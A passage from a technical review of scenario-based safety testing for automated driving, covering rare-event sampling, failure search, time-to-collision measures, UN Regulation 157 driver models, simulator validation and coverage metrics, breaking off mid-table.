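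de Gelder and colleagues built their new density from the most critical cut-ins in a first round of 10,000 random draws, then simulated 10,000 more. The number of runs contributed little to the uncertainty of their result. The way they fitted the traffic data mattered far more. Kernel density estimation places a small hill of probability on every recorded cut-in, while a normalising flow is a neural network that reshapes a bell curve until it matches the data. The estimated crash probability was about 40 times higher with the kernel method, and nobody knows the true value. The flow described ordinary cut-ins better. For extreme cut-ins, where crashes happen, the kernel method was better with little data and about equal with more.

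Subset simulation estimates the probability of rare failures in steps. If one in ten cut-ins becomes uncomfortable, one in ten of those becomes dangerous, and one in ten of the dangerous ones ends in a crash, the crash probability is one in 1,000. Testers can estimate the probability of each step from a modest number of runs. Practitioners consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of industrial testing, already use similar techniques and named scenarios with many parameters as the main limitation.

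### Searching for failures

An optimiser uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones. *Finding Needles in Haystack* (2023) gives an example in which a tool searched for cut-ins that brought the cars within one second of colliding. The tool first simulated 64 cut-ins spread over three parameters and fitted a statistical model to predict the outcomes of untried ones. It used this model to choose six more batches of ten, then described the dangerous region with a probability distribution. Most of 200 new cut-ins drawn from that distribution came within the one-second limit, many more than among 200 drawn evenly from the whole range.

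An optimiser can vary only the parameters it is given. In the case study with the Halton sequence, these were the ego vehicle's speed and a safe distance, but the same two values gave different results on different roads. Zhao and colleagues make the more basic objection that a search for the worst case ignores how likely that case is. Its result therefore contains too little information about real-world risk and may be an unfair way to compare two designs.

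| Method | Where the tests fall | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| Grid or Halton sequence | Evenly across the ranges | A map of failures; a risk estimate only if each point is weighted by its frequency |
| Random draws from traffic data | Mostly on ordinary cut-ins | A risk estimate, after very many runs |
| Importance sampling | Mostly on dangerous cut-ins | A risk estimate, after reweighting |
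| Subset simulation | Step by step towards failure | A risk estimate |
| Optimisation | Wherever failure seems likely | A list of faults, with no estimate of risk |

The methods also work in combination. The failures that an optimiser finds can show testers where to concentrate their importance sampling.

### Time to collision and other measures of danger

To guide a search or rank its results, engineers need a numerical measure of how dangerous a scenario became. The most widely used is time to collision (TTC), the gap divided by the closing speed. In the concrete cut-in described earlier, the TTC is 3.6 seconds.

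Time to collision (TTC) is undefined when the following car is not faster than the car ahead. *SevDiff* (Laughter, 2026) therefore uses the inverse of TTC, which is zero in that case. But the inverse also misses some dangers. If two cars drive five metres apart at a constant 120 km/h, the inverse is zero, although the follower would have almost no chance of avoiding a collision if the car ahead braked hard. Time headway, the time the follower needs to cover the gap, would reveal this danger because it is only 0.15 seconds.

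Situations with the same TTC can also require very different braking. The steady deceleration that just avoids contact is the closing speed divided by twice the TTC. At a TTC of 2 seconds, a closing speed of 5 m/s requires 1.25 m/s², which passengers would barely notice, while a closing speed of 20 m/s requires 5 m/s², which is an emergency stop. A single TTC threshold for the whole class would not distinguish between these two cases.

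A scenario can be critical even if the function has not failed. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) defines critical scenarios as those with a potential risk of harm that developers need to consider explicitly. If another driver moves in 5 metres ahead at a closing speed of 10 m/s, the TTC is half a second before the function can act. Conversely, if a car moves in 60 metres ahead at the example's closing speed of 20 km/h (5.56 m/s) and the function fails to notice it for six seconds, the TTC is still 4.8 seconds, so a search for low values would miss a serious perception failure.

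Testers therefore need a pass criterion as well as a measure of danger. A test case combines both with a concrete scenario. ISO 34505, published in 2025, gives methods for evaluating test scenarios and generating test cases from them.

Programs that apply pass criteria automatically also make mistakes. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) started from 1,000 simulated drives, of which an existing testing tool had flagged 169 as failures. Human reviewers found that 13 of the 169 had the wrong combination of failure labels, and they could not reach a decision on another 19. Of the 169 flagged drives, 150 involved a red light and only 23 involved a collision.

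### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

The motorway function has a legal pass criterion for collisions. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, and forbids them to cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. An annex gives guidance on three critical scenarios: a car cuts in, a car ahead cuts out and reveals an obstacle, or a car ahead brakes suddenly. A scenario counts as preventable if a simulated "competent and careful" human driver would avoid the collision.

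The annex offers two models of this driver. In the first, the driver becomes alert when the other car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.59 m/s². If the gap is closing at 10 m/s and the other car holds its speed, the ego vehicle gains this much ground before the speeds match:

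```
Before braking:      10 × (0.4 + 0.75)             = 11.50 m
Braking builds up:   10 × 0.6 − 12.65 × 0.6³ / 6   =  5.54 m
Full braking:        7.72² / (2 × 7.59)            =  3.93 m
Total                                              = 20.97 m
```

Here 12.65 m/s³ is the rate at which the braking builds up, and 7.72 m/s is the closing speed left when the braking reaches full strength. The smallest gap at which this driver avoids the collision is therefore about 21 metres. The driver sees danger only when the TTC is below 2 seconds. The TTC is 2.1 seconds at 21 metres but falls to 1.7 by the end of the 0.4-second evaluation, so the driver does brake.

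The main text of the regulation contains a separate, binding rule for cut-ins. The function must avoid the collision if the other car holds a lower speed, its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and

```
TTC > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35
```

where *v* is the closing speed in m/s and TTC is in seconds. The first term corresponds to steady braking at 6 m/s², and the second allows a delay of 0.35 seconds. At 10 m/s the limit is 1.18 seconds, or 11.8 metres.

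The two distances differ mainly because they apply at different moments. The rule applies to the gap when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, well after the model driver has become alert. If a car 1.8 metres wide starts from the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide and moves sideways at 1 m/s, it reaches that position 0.78 seconds after the model driver becomes alert. In that time the gap shrinks from 21 to about 13 metres, so the binding rule is slightly stricter than the driver model in this case.

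| Closing speed | Lowest TTC at which the function must avoid a collision | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.81 s | 4.5 m |
| 30 km/h | 1.04 s | 8.7 m |
| 36 km/h (10 m/s) | 1.18 s | 11.8 m |
| 50 km/h | 1.51 s | 20.9 m |

The illustrative class has gaps of at least 10 metres and closing speeds of at most 30 km/h, so a collision almost anywhere in it would be a failure of the function. The exceptions are cars that move sideways so fast that they are visible for less than 0.72 seconds, which means faster than about 1.6 m/s with the same car and lane as above. The truck that pulls out at 80 km/h in front of an ego vehicle travelling at 130 km/h lies outside the class, and the function has to avoid it only if the gap exceeds 20.9 metres.

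In the second model, the driver anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it. The two drivers behave very differently in the concrete cut-in, where the ego vehicle drives at 120 km/h and the other car moves in 20 metres ahead at 100 km/h. The first driver does nothing until the TTC has fallen from 3.6 to 2 seconds, when 11 metres remain. The second considers what would happen if the other car braked hard and, after a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, brakes, building up to 4 m/s². De Gelder and colleagues used a driver based on this model in their risk estimates.

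For the other two scenarios, a driver in the first model who follows at a time headway of 2 seconds can avoid either a stationary vehicle revealed by a cut-out or a car ahead that brakes at up to 1 g. The published data sheets cover speeds only up to 60 km/h, the original limit of the regulation, so the manufacturer of a 130 km/h function would have to run the models at higher speeds. Both models assume a dry road with a friction coefficient of 1.0, so their braking figures are too optimistic for the cut-in in spray.

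A collision in an unpreventable scenario does not by itself break the cut-in rule, but the function must not switch off or unreasonably change its control strategy in such a scenario. The United Nations text also anticipates that automated systems will avoid some collisions that the model driver cannot.

To pass a cut-in test, the function must avoid the collision and restore its following distance without harsh braking, unless it needs an emergency manoeuvre. The regulation allows an emergency manoeuvre only when braking below 5 m/s² cannot prevent the collision. The concrete cut-in requires less than 1 m/s², so an emergency stop would be the wrong response. Testers can use the same criterion to judge how the function responds to the phantom objects in spray.

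### Is scenario generation ready for SOTIF?

ISO 21448 requires scenarios but does not prescribe a technique for generating them. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, examined whether published techniques meet the standard's needs. They selected 159 articles from 892 search results and sorted them into five groups. Most derive scenarios from recorded data. Others use optimisation, combine scenario elements systematically or rely on experts, and a few choose scenarios at random.

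Birkemeyer and colleagues derived two requirements from ISO 21448. The scenarios must cover the ODD and foreseeable misuse, and they must help reduce the number of hazardous scenarios, particularly unknown ones. No technique met both requirements. Optimisation finds hazardous scenarios, but it concentrates on the movements of other road users and can get stuck in one dangerous region of the test space and miss others. Combining scenario elements covers more of the test space but does not specifically look for hazardous scenarios. Recorded data gives realistic scenarios but is limited to what the recordings contain. Experts can add any scenario they think of, but they cannot produce as many as are needed.

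They also looked for gaps and found that the automated techniques had left out ordinary things: gravel, yellow lane markings, motorcycles, snow and a broken bulb in a traffic light. Temporary changes such as roadworks received the least attention overall. These gaps matter less for a limited ODD, which Birkemeyer and colleagues think can be covered. Tests of a motorway function can omit gravel, but not motorcycles or the yellow markings used at roadworks in some countries.

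They recommend combining the techniques, scaling them up, and developing a measure of scenario quality that does not depend on how the scenarios were generated. Two years later, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 31 studies in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* and again found no standard measures and too little coverage of specific ODDs. Without such measures, two generators said to find "more failures" may have tested different systems against different criteria.

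### What recent generators have found

*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) combines several techniques and gives the clearest account of its failures among the recent experiments. The team tested the planning software of Baidu Apollo 7.0, an open-source Level 4 system. They read its code to find how it moves from one driving situation to another, for example from following a lane to stopping at a sign. They combined 30 such transitions with behaviours of another car based on ISO 34502, which gave 712 starting scenarios. A genetic algorithm then varied these scenarios and kept those that scored as most dangerous.

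In 20,635 tests, the tool recorded 520 hazardous behaviours, which Kim and colleagues traced to 15 causes. In 407 of them, the car stood still too long or failed to complete its task, such as pulling over in an emergency, but did not crash. Only 20 were plain collisions with a car cutting in. In one of the other collisions, the planner had reliably detected the stationary car from 20 metres away and could have stopped in about 6.5 metres, but software meant to keep the ride comfortable prevented full braking. Kim and colleagues fixed four of the causes, and the failures disappeared.

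The full tool and random testing each ran for nine hours. The tool found ten distinct bugs, while random testing found four, all in the first three hours. This is good evidence that the search finds faults faster than random testing. The tool's failure rate of 2.5 per cent is not a risk estimate, however, because the search was designed to find failures. The test map also had a speed limit of 40 km/h, so the results transfer poorly to motorways.

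Language models can generate test scenarios from written accounts. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, used one to turn US records of automated-vehicle crashes into scenarios for the MetaDrive simulator, and found failures of the driving system using at most 20 scenarios. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) converts crash reports into scenarios for Autoware, an open-source driving system. Its automatic checks found as many rule violations as human assessors did in most of the cases examined. Both approaches can recover detail that a parameter range leaves out, but they start from crashes that have already happened.

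A language model can also generate scenarios. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, one model proposed scenarios, a second critiqued them, and measurements from each simulation guided the next proposals. The tests used a simulated indoor robot rather than a car. The robot completed fewer runs in the model-generated scenarios than in random ones, with 512 scenarios from each method and 50 runs of each scenario.

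Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into examples that resemble their training data, and engineers can steer the process towards dangerous scenarios. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) steers simulated cars to cut in aggressively and brake suddenly in front of several planners, which exposed failures that standard benchmarks had missed. Laughter's SevDiff lets a tester request a specific TTC. For targets of 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, all 300 samples at each target came within half a second of the request, but at 5 seconds only 39 per cent did. Laughter did not test a driving system with these samples. The model produces 12 summary values, such as average speed and smallest gap, so a tester would still need to construct the cars' paths.

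Generated scenarios can improve a driving system as well as test it. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained two learned planners on scenes that targeted each one's weaknesses. The collision rate fell from 28.0 to 12.2 per cent for the first and from 37.5 to 19.2 per cent for the second. Dangerous scenes not tailored to either planner helped the first but not the second. These were closed-loop tests, in which the planner's actions change what happens next. Scores from open-loop tests, which replay fixed recordings, did not follow the same pattern, so they are a poor way to judge how a function handles a cut-in.

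### Realism and frequency

The more strongly a generator seeks failures, the more likely it is to produce unrealistic driving. For example, a car that swerves into the ego vehicle from half a metre away causes a crash every time, so the test reveals nothing about the function. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) calls balancing the search for failures against realism the central challenge for these methods.

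Filtering removes many unsuitable scenarios. *CriticalScenes* (2026) attempted 1,060 dangerous interactions and found physically feasible paths for 979, but accepted only 188 after further selection, automatic checks and visual inspection. *SaFeR* (2026) restricts the opposing car to moves that a model of normal traffic considers likely, then compares the car's speeds and accelerations with recorded ones. This restriction can exclude realistic crashes, which often involve abnormal driving. *RCG* (2025), which bases its scenarios on real crashes, criticises a rival generator for implausible manoeuvres but allows cars to leave the road, since they often do in such crashes.

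Human judgement is another check. In *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), 30 licensed drivers rated generated scenarios 4.77 out of 5 for plausibility and 4.93 for danger. The plausibility score shows only that the drivers believe such events could happen. People may find a cut-in equally plausible whether it occurs once every thousand kilometres or once every hundred million.

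Frequency has to come from traffic data. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) describes each cut-in by its gap, up to 90 metres, and the speed at which the gap changes, and assigns it a frequency measured in real driving. Testers could use such data to look up how often cut-ins similar to a generated one occur. For a failure that also requires spray and darkness, they would need the frequency of the whole combination, which few recordings contain. Even without these conditions, the most dangerous cut-ins lie at the extremes of the data, where recordings are sparse and the choice of fitting method changed de Gelder and colleagues' estimate 40-fold.

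## When can a simulated test count as evidence?

A simulated test is evidence only about the parts of reality that the simulator reproduces accurately enough for the question being asked. A simulation of the dry cut-in can show whether the ego vehicle brakes in time if the virtual brakes and tyres behave like the real ones. It provides no evidence about the effects of spray if water does not obscure the virtual camera's view.

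The reality gap is the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real one. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of this gap and describes two ways it misleads testers. If the simulated test is easier than the real one, it hides failures and creates false confidence. If it is harder, it creates false alarms, and engineers then spend time tracking down defects in the simulator. False confidence is the greater danger for a safety argument, because people rarely investigate a test the function has passed.

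### What each test environment reproduces

Testers can start with a fully simulated car and replace its parts with real ones:

| Environment | What is real | What is simulated or staged | Use for the cut-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | The driving software | Computer hardware, car, sensors, traffic, weather | Thousands of combinations of speed and gap |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Also the control unit | Car, traffic, weather and usually the sensor signals | Whether the control unit reacts in time |
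| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Also the car | All or part of the traffic | Hard braking with no risk of a collision |
| Test track | Car, sensors and road surface | The other car's manoeuvre, sometimes the spray | Spray, at a few speeds and gaps |
| Public road | Everything | Nothing | Cut-ins as drivers perform them, but not on demand |

Labels such as "vehicle-in-the-loop" do not specify exactly which components are real. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes three ways to show virtual traffic to a real car on a test bed. The simulator can send a finished list of objects, which bypasses the sensors and the perception software; send raw sensor data, which bypasses only the sensors; or stimulate the real sensors over the air. Two vehicle-in-the-loop tests of the same cut-in may therefore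 differ in whether they use the car's camera. Lambertenghi and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by recording separately whether each of six components is real: the road and weather, the other road users, perception, localisation, the car's motion, and the control computer with its software.

Engineers can also run new software on recorded sensor data. Recordings like those from the spray tests by Walz and colleagues would show whether a new detector finds the car more often. But the recording is fixed, so the distance to the car in the images stays the same even if the new software would have braked a second earlier.

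Track tests have limits too. Betschinske and colleagues point out that repeatable results require precise control of every vehicle involved, and that nobody can reproduce the same weather on another day.

### Repeating a track test in simulation

To validate a simulator, engineers run a scenario on the track, repeat it in simulation and compare the results. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest three steps. In the first two, the virtual car follows the real car's path, and the automated driving system does not steer or brake. Engineers compare the raw sensor data first and then the objects that the perception software detects. In the third step, the system drives, and they compare the whole run. If the results diverge only in the third step, a likely cause is an error in the model of the car's motion.

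The scenarios for this comparison should differ from those that engineers used to tune the simulator. Otherwise, agreement may show only that the tuning worked.

Suppose the smallest gap during a cut-in is 11 metres on the track and 13 metres in simulation, an error of 18 per cent. That single figure ignores the rest of the manoeuvre, so engineers also compare whole curves. One measure that Ciuffo and colleagues present, the Sprague-Geers metric, separates errors of size from errors of timing:

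```
Size error:    d_M = √(Σ sim² / Σ real²) − 1
Timing error:  d_P = (1/π) × arccos( Σ(sim × real) / √(Σ sim² × Σ real²) )
```

The sums run over all moments in the recording. If the simulated car brakes at the same moments as the real one but always 10 per cent harder, d_M is 0.1 and d_P is 0. If it brakes equally hard but later, d_M is 0 and d_P rises.

Correlation, another common measure, can be high despite a dangerous error. A simulated gap that is 2 metres too wide at every moment correlates perfectly with the real one. *VP-AutoTest* (2025), which describes a platform for mixed physical and virtual testing, uses correlation together with measures of error size and frequency content.

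Engineers also have to align the two recordings in time, often at the moment a signal first reaches a set level. For the cut-in, they should align them when the other car crosses the lane marking. Aligning them at the start of braking would erase any difference in reaction time.

When results vary from run to run, engineers can compare simulated and track results with a statistical test such as the t-test. The test assumes that the simulator is accurate unless there is enough evidence against it, so an inaccurate simulator is more likely to pass when there are few track runs. If five track runs have an average smallest gap of 11 metres and a standard deviation of 3 metres, a simulated value of 13 metres gives *t* = 1.49. The simulator passes because this is below the critical value of 2.78 at the 5 per cent level. With twenty runs and the same average and spread, *t* is 2.98, the critical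 value is 2.09, and the simulator fails. Passing is therefore weak evidence of accuracy unless the engineers decided beforehand how large an error they could accept and ran enough tests to detect it.

They also have to compare the right quantities. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares measurements from a real test vehicle with 98 simulated runs. The simulated and real vehicles performed the same rotation, but peak sideways acceleration in simulation was between 3.5 and 11 times the real value, and peak roll was only about a tenth of the real value. Stunt driving is far harder to simulate than lane keeping, so errors this large need not occur in a cut-in. Still, comparing only the rotation would have missed them. Only 61 of the 235 studies in the review by Lambertenghi and colleagues report measures from more than one of four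 families: sensing and perception, the driving system's behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

### How far the agreement extends

A successful comparison is evidence of the simulator's accuracy only within the range of conditions that the physical tests covered, known as the validation domain. Suppose the track tests of the cut-in used speeds of 60 to 100 km/h and gaps of 20 to 60 metres. A simulated cut-in at 130 km/h with a gap of 10 metres is outside the domain, although it belongs to the same scenario class. Ciuffo and colleagues expect manufacturers to declare how far they extrapolate beyond the domain.

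Speed and gap do not fully define the domain. The concrete cut-in described earlier needs less than 1 m/s² of braking, which hardly strains the tyres. A crude model in which braking force grows with brake pressure could match this test perfectly and still let the virtual car brake at 12 m/s² on a dry road, more than ordinary tyres can deliver. Ciuffo and colleagues therefore repeat the recommendation to define the domain by acceleration and steering frequency as well. They also place more confidence in models built on physical laws than in models fitted to measurements, which have little basis for extrapolation.

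Track tests also leave gaps within the domain. The illustrative class has four parameters, so testing every combination of their lowest and highest values takes 2⁴ = 16 track tests, and adding one in the middle makes 17. Agreement between simulation and track at all 17 points is evidence about the points in between only if the simulator's error changes smoothly, and driving software can turn a small error into a different outcome. For example, if the software discards objects that only the radar reports, and a slightly too good virtual camera detects a car that the real camera misses, the virtual car will brake when the real one does not.

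One cautious response is to stay close to the physical tests. Wagner, in *Efficient Scenario-Based Assessment of Automated Driving Systems through Virtual Testing*, re-simulates real test drives, compares the simulations with the drives, and then varies the scenario locally. This does not settle how far a variation may differ from the original. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, give an example of formal reasoning about how synthetic and real results align, but call it only a first step.

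Ciuffo and colleagues consider it practically impossible to set meaningful thresholds for every kind of simulator. They recommend judging a simulator's overall credibility, which also depends on the input data, the correctness of the code, the treatment of uncertainty and its operators' skills. The credibility a simulator needs depends on its use. At the lowest of four levels, developers use simulation only to learn about the system, and it receives no credit towards certification. At the second, they use it to help choose critical points to test. At the third, simulation receives credit for part of the test space, and physical tests cover the rest. At the fourth, it replaces physical tests altogether.

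### Traffic is easier to simulate than perception

If a scenario class is difficult because of how other vehicles move, the simulator mainly needs correct positions, speeds and vehicle dynamics. Engineers can record the path of a car that cuts in and replay it. Several ISO standards describe how to validate models of a car's motion. However, the replayed car does not react to the ego vehicle, so the replay is unrealistic if a real driver would have changed course or speed in response.

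Spray, glare and sensor noise are harder to simulate because the simulator has to reproduce what the sensor receives. Ciuffo and colleagues distinguish three levels of fidelity in lidar and radar models. A low-fidelity model reads the objects directly from the simulator and removes those that are hidden or out of range. It never misses a visible car or reports a phantom one, so it cannot reveal either hazard identified earlier for the cut-in in spray.

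A medium-fidelity model adds the effects of weather and the probabilities of missed and false detections. But those probabilities are inputs to the simulation, and they include what the developers want to find out, such as the chance of missing a car ten metres ahead in spray at night. Unless the probabilities are based on physical measurements, the simulation only reproduces what the developers assumed.

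High-fidelity models calculate the physical processes in the sensor, which takes a lot of computing power. The camera effects to check include lens flare, automatic exposure and the fringes around bright lights. These could matter for the cut-in, because the detector in the spray tests did worst at night with the other car's brake lights on.

Engineers can validate a sensor model explicitly, by comparing its raw output with the real sensor's, or implicitly, by running both outputs through the perception software and comparing the detected objects. The implicit check is more relevant to safety, because a simulated image can look realistic to a person and still lead to a different detection. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) examines whether the gap between simulated and real test conditions is measurable and whether it changes the conclusion of the test. For the cut-in,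 the second question is whether the ego vehicle brakes in virtual spray whenever it would brake in real spray.

### How SUNRISE assigns tests to environments

ISO 34505 lists the test platform among the necessary characteristics of a test case. From September 2022 to August 2025, the European research project SUNRISE developed a framework for choosing the platform and for other steps of safety assessment, according to CORDIS, the European Union's research information service. The framework's three main blocks are defining the scenarios, turning them into tests in suitable environments, and analysing the results in a safety argument.

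Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD*, automated the choice of test environment. They use the same template to describe what a test requires and what an environment can provide. The template contains the ODD parameters and four ratings from 1 (low) to 3 (high), which cover protection from danger during the test, the complexity the environment can handle, the fidelity of the surroundings and the fidelity of the system under test. A program compares the two descriptions and rejects an environment that falls short on any item.

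In an example from Skoglund and colleagues, a camera at a loading dock monitors the area behind a reversing truck. Low sun from certain directions causes glare, which the open-source simulator CARLA cannot reproduce reliably. The researchers therefore lowered CARLA's rating for the fidelity of the system under test from 2 to 1 whenever the sun is at most 10 degrees above the horizon and its compass direction is between 116 and 136 degrees. For a test under these conditions, the program rejected CARLA and accepted a set-up with a physical scale-model truck. The researchers also advise repeating tests near or beyond a simulator's validated limits in a more reliable environment.

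The program applies only the limits someone has entered, so it would have accepted CARLA if nobody had entered one for glare. The three-step ratings are also coarse, and the comparison does not yet handle quantities that have both a lower and an upper limit, such as temperature.

Under this method, testers would simulate most dry cut-ins for the motorway function and run those in spray on the track. For a cut-in in spray at 130 km/h with a gap of 10 metres, neither environment might be suitable, because the simulator is not accurate enough and the track test is too dangerous. Testers could then measure how spray affects the sensors at a safe distance or at a standstill, use the measurements in a simulation, and count the result as weaker evidence.

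### A truck that docked in simulation and at small scale

*Demonstrating a Scenario-Based Safety Assurance Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the SUNRISE framework to a truck that reverses its trailer to a loading dock. The same driving software controlled a full-size truck in CARLA and a 1:14 scale model in a car park:

| Starting position | Simulated runs | Scale-model runs | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
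| The same every time | 50 | 10 | Both stopped slightly to the left, with similar sideways errors after scaling; lengthwise errors were larger in simulation |
| Varied | 200 | 17 | Both strayed most just after the start and in the turn, but by different amounts in the turn |

The 17 physical runs started from one central position and 16 extreme ones, all of which the simulation included. The similar pattern is encouraging, but the experiment does not establish how accurate the simulator is for a real truck. The experimenters defined the scenario from recorded manoeuvres of a full-size truck but did not repeat these tests with one. One explanation in the paper for the larger lengthwise errors is the greater momentum of a full-size vehicle, so they may reflect the difference in scale and not a defect in the simulator. Scaling also magnifies measurement errors, since a centimetre on the model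 corresponds to 14 centimetres on the truck. Positioning the model by remote control added further variation.

### Combining the results

Testers who follow the framework typically run ordinary docking manoeuvres in simulation and use physical tests for unusual cases, such as extreme starting angles or poor visibility. In the demonstration, however, testers used both environments for ordinary and extreme starting positions, and all the runs took place in clear daylight. Under the framework, testers evaluate the results from all environments against measures fixed in advance, such as whether the truck stays inside a safety zone, and check how much of the test space the tests cover. Once the tests meet the completion criteria, the results go into a safety argument that supports a decision to pass or fail the system. According to CCAM, the European partnership for automated mobility, if the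 evidence is insufficient, users change the scenarios, the environments or the test plan and test again.

Merging evidence from such different sources into one complete and consistent argument is the hardest part of the combination, and the demonstration leaves it to future work. The demonstration also covered only whether the environments would suit object detection tests, and did not include any such tests.

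*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) adds that each result in the argument has value only if the tools behind it have been validated. These tools include the simulator's models, the scenario database, the sampling method and the dummy vehicles on the track. If 720 simulated cut-ins rely on 17 track comparisons for validation, those comparisons limit how much the simulations can prove. If a later track test within the validated range contradicted the simulator, the developers would have to explain the difference before relying on simulated results for similar conditions, and running more simulations with the same models would not help.

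## How is coverage of the known classes measured?

Coverage is the degree to which a set of tests represents the situations that it should stand for. A coverage figure for the motorway function can answer any of three questions:

| Question | Example of a gap |
|---|---|
| Does the catalogue of classes reach every part of the ODD? | The ODD includes tunnels, but no class does |
| Have testers run every class? | Nobody has tested a cut-in in fog at night |
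| Have they tested the values within each class densely enough? | Every cut-in tested in rain had a gap of more than 30 metres |

A team's coverage can be 100 per cent by one measure and close to zero by another, so a coverage percentage means little unless the team also states what it counted.

### Reaching every part of the ODD

The simplest measure of a catalogue's coverage is the share of ODD values that occur in at least one class. The 1,296 classes described earlier combine 14 values for the surroundings. One of these, snow, lies outside the ODD, which leaves 13. If the ODD also allows tunnels and roadworks, which no class includes, the catalogue covers 13 of 15 values, or 87 per cent.

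Developers who draw their tests from recorded traffic also need enough examples of each class. To check this, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, pair every tag with every scenario category and count the recorded scenarios:

```
Tag coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(tag, category)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)
```

*N* is the number of scenarios in the category that carry the tag, and *n* is the number the developers want. If *n* is 10 and the database holds four cut-ins tagged "rain", the pairing of cut-ins and rain contributes 4 of a possible 10 points. Extra scenarios in other pairings cannot make up for the shortage, because each pairing counts for at most *n* points.

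They applied this to HighD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. They treated each vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle and extracted over 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories, including 2,992 cut-ins. Their 18 tags described the types, positions and movements of the surrounding vehicles. With *n* = 10, tag coverage was 100 per cent. With *n* = 100, their counts give about 97 per cent. Nine of the 180 pairings of category and tag have fewer than 100 scenarios, and eight of these are in categories where the ego vehicle changes lanes, a manoeuvre the motorway function never performs.

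The full score is weaker evidence than it looks. A tag applies if any surrounding vehicle fits it, so in some of the 2,273 cut-ins tagged "truck", the truck is not the vehicle that cuts in. No tag covers weather or light, so the score provides no evidence about the cut-in at night in spray.

De Gelder and colleagues also checked whether the categories covered everything in the recordings. About 75 per cent of the recorded moments belonged to at least one scenario. In the rest, there was either no other vehicle or none whose behaviour fitted a category. Adding a category for "no leading vehicle" would raise the figure to 100 per cent. They then measured what share of nearby vehicles had a main role in at least one scenario. It was 100 per cent for vehicles in the same lane up to 10 metres ahead, but fell when they included vehicles further away or in other lanes. Developers can use low scores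 to find where a category may be missing.

### Counting classes with a tree

To calculate what share of the classes occurs in a set of drives, testers need to know how many classes are possible. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* defines classes that do not overlap and counts them using a tree of features. It adds the class counts of branches that exclude one another, multiplies the counts when a class must include something from every branch, and doubles the count for an optional feature.

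The smallest tree in the study describes urban roads. A junction allows three manoeuvres. A single-lane road has a stop sign, a yield sign, a red light or none of these, which makes four classes. On a multi-lane road, the car keeps or changes its lane, with or without a red light, which makes another four. The total is 3 + 4 + 4 = 11, and coverage follows directly:

```
Class coverage = classes observed at least once / classes possible in the tree
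```

The experimenters ran 100 simulations of five minutes each in CARLA and analysed them from the viewpoint of every vehicle. This produced 113,767 segments totalling 1,104 hours. The simulated traffic lasted only 8.3 hours, so many segments show the same events from different vehicles.

| Features in the tree | Possible classes | Observed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 11 | 11 | 100% |
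| Weather, time of day, traffic density | 42 | 41 | 98% |
| Roads and traffic | 360 | 175 | 49% |
| All features | 5,040 | 1,338 | 27% |

The same recordings therefore cover anywhere from 27 to 100 per cent of the classes, depending on the tree. They miss 3,702 classes in the largest tree, too many to read through usefully, so the experimenters looked for pairs of features that never occurred together and found only five. One pair was a yield sign and dense traffic, which never occurred together because the only junction with a yield sign on the maps was on a small side road. A tester can close that gap by adding a map, but running more simulations on the old maps would hardly help.

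### Testing every pair of values

When testers cannot afford to run every class, they can use combinatorial testing, which *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes is among the suggestions in the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448. They choose a number *t* and require every combination of values for any *t* attributes to occur in at least one test:

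```
t-wise coverage = t-way combinations that occur in some test / all feasible t-way combinations
```

The catalogue has five attributes: four road geometries, three lane counts, four kinds of weather, three kinds of light and nine manoeuvres. There are 199 possible pairs of values from two different attributes. Manoeuvres and road geometries account for 9 × 4 = 36 of these pairs. Each test contains only one of those 36, so testing every pair takes at least 36 tests, and 36 are enough for this catalogue.

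In a set of exactly 36 tests, each manoeuvre occurs four times. The cut-in from the left might receive these four:

| Road | Lanes | Weather | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Two | Dry | Night |
| Bend | Three | Rain | Day |
| Entry | Four | Fog | Twilight |
| Exit | Two | Snow | Day |

The 36 tests combine the cut-in with every value of the other parameters at least once, and another test combines rain with night. But only one test combines the cut-in with rain, and it takes place by day. The cut-in in spray at night therefore remains untested, although pairwise coverage is 100 per cent. The tests leave out 1,260 of the 1,296 classes and at least 465 of the 825 possible combinations of three values.

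Higher values of *t* close such gaps at a price:

| Attributes combined | Combinations to cover | Tests needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
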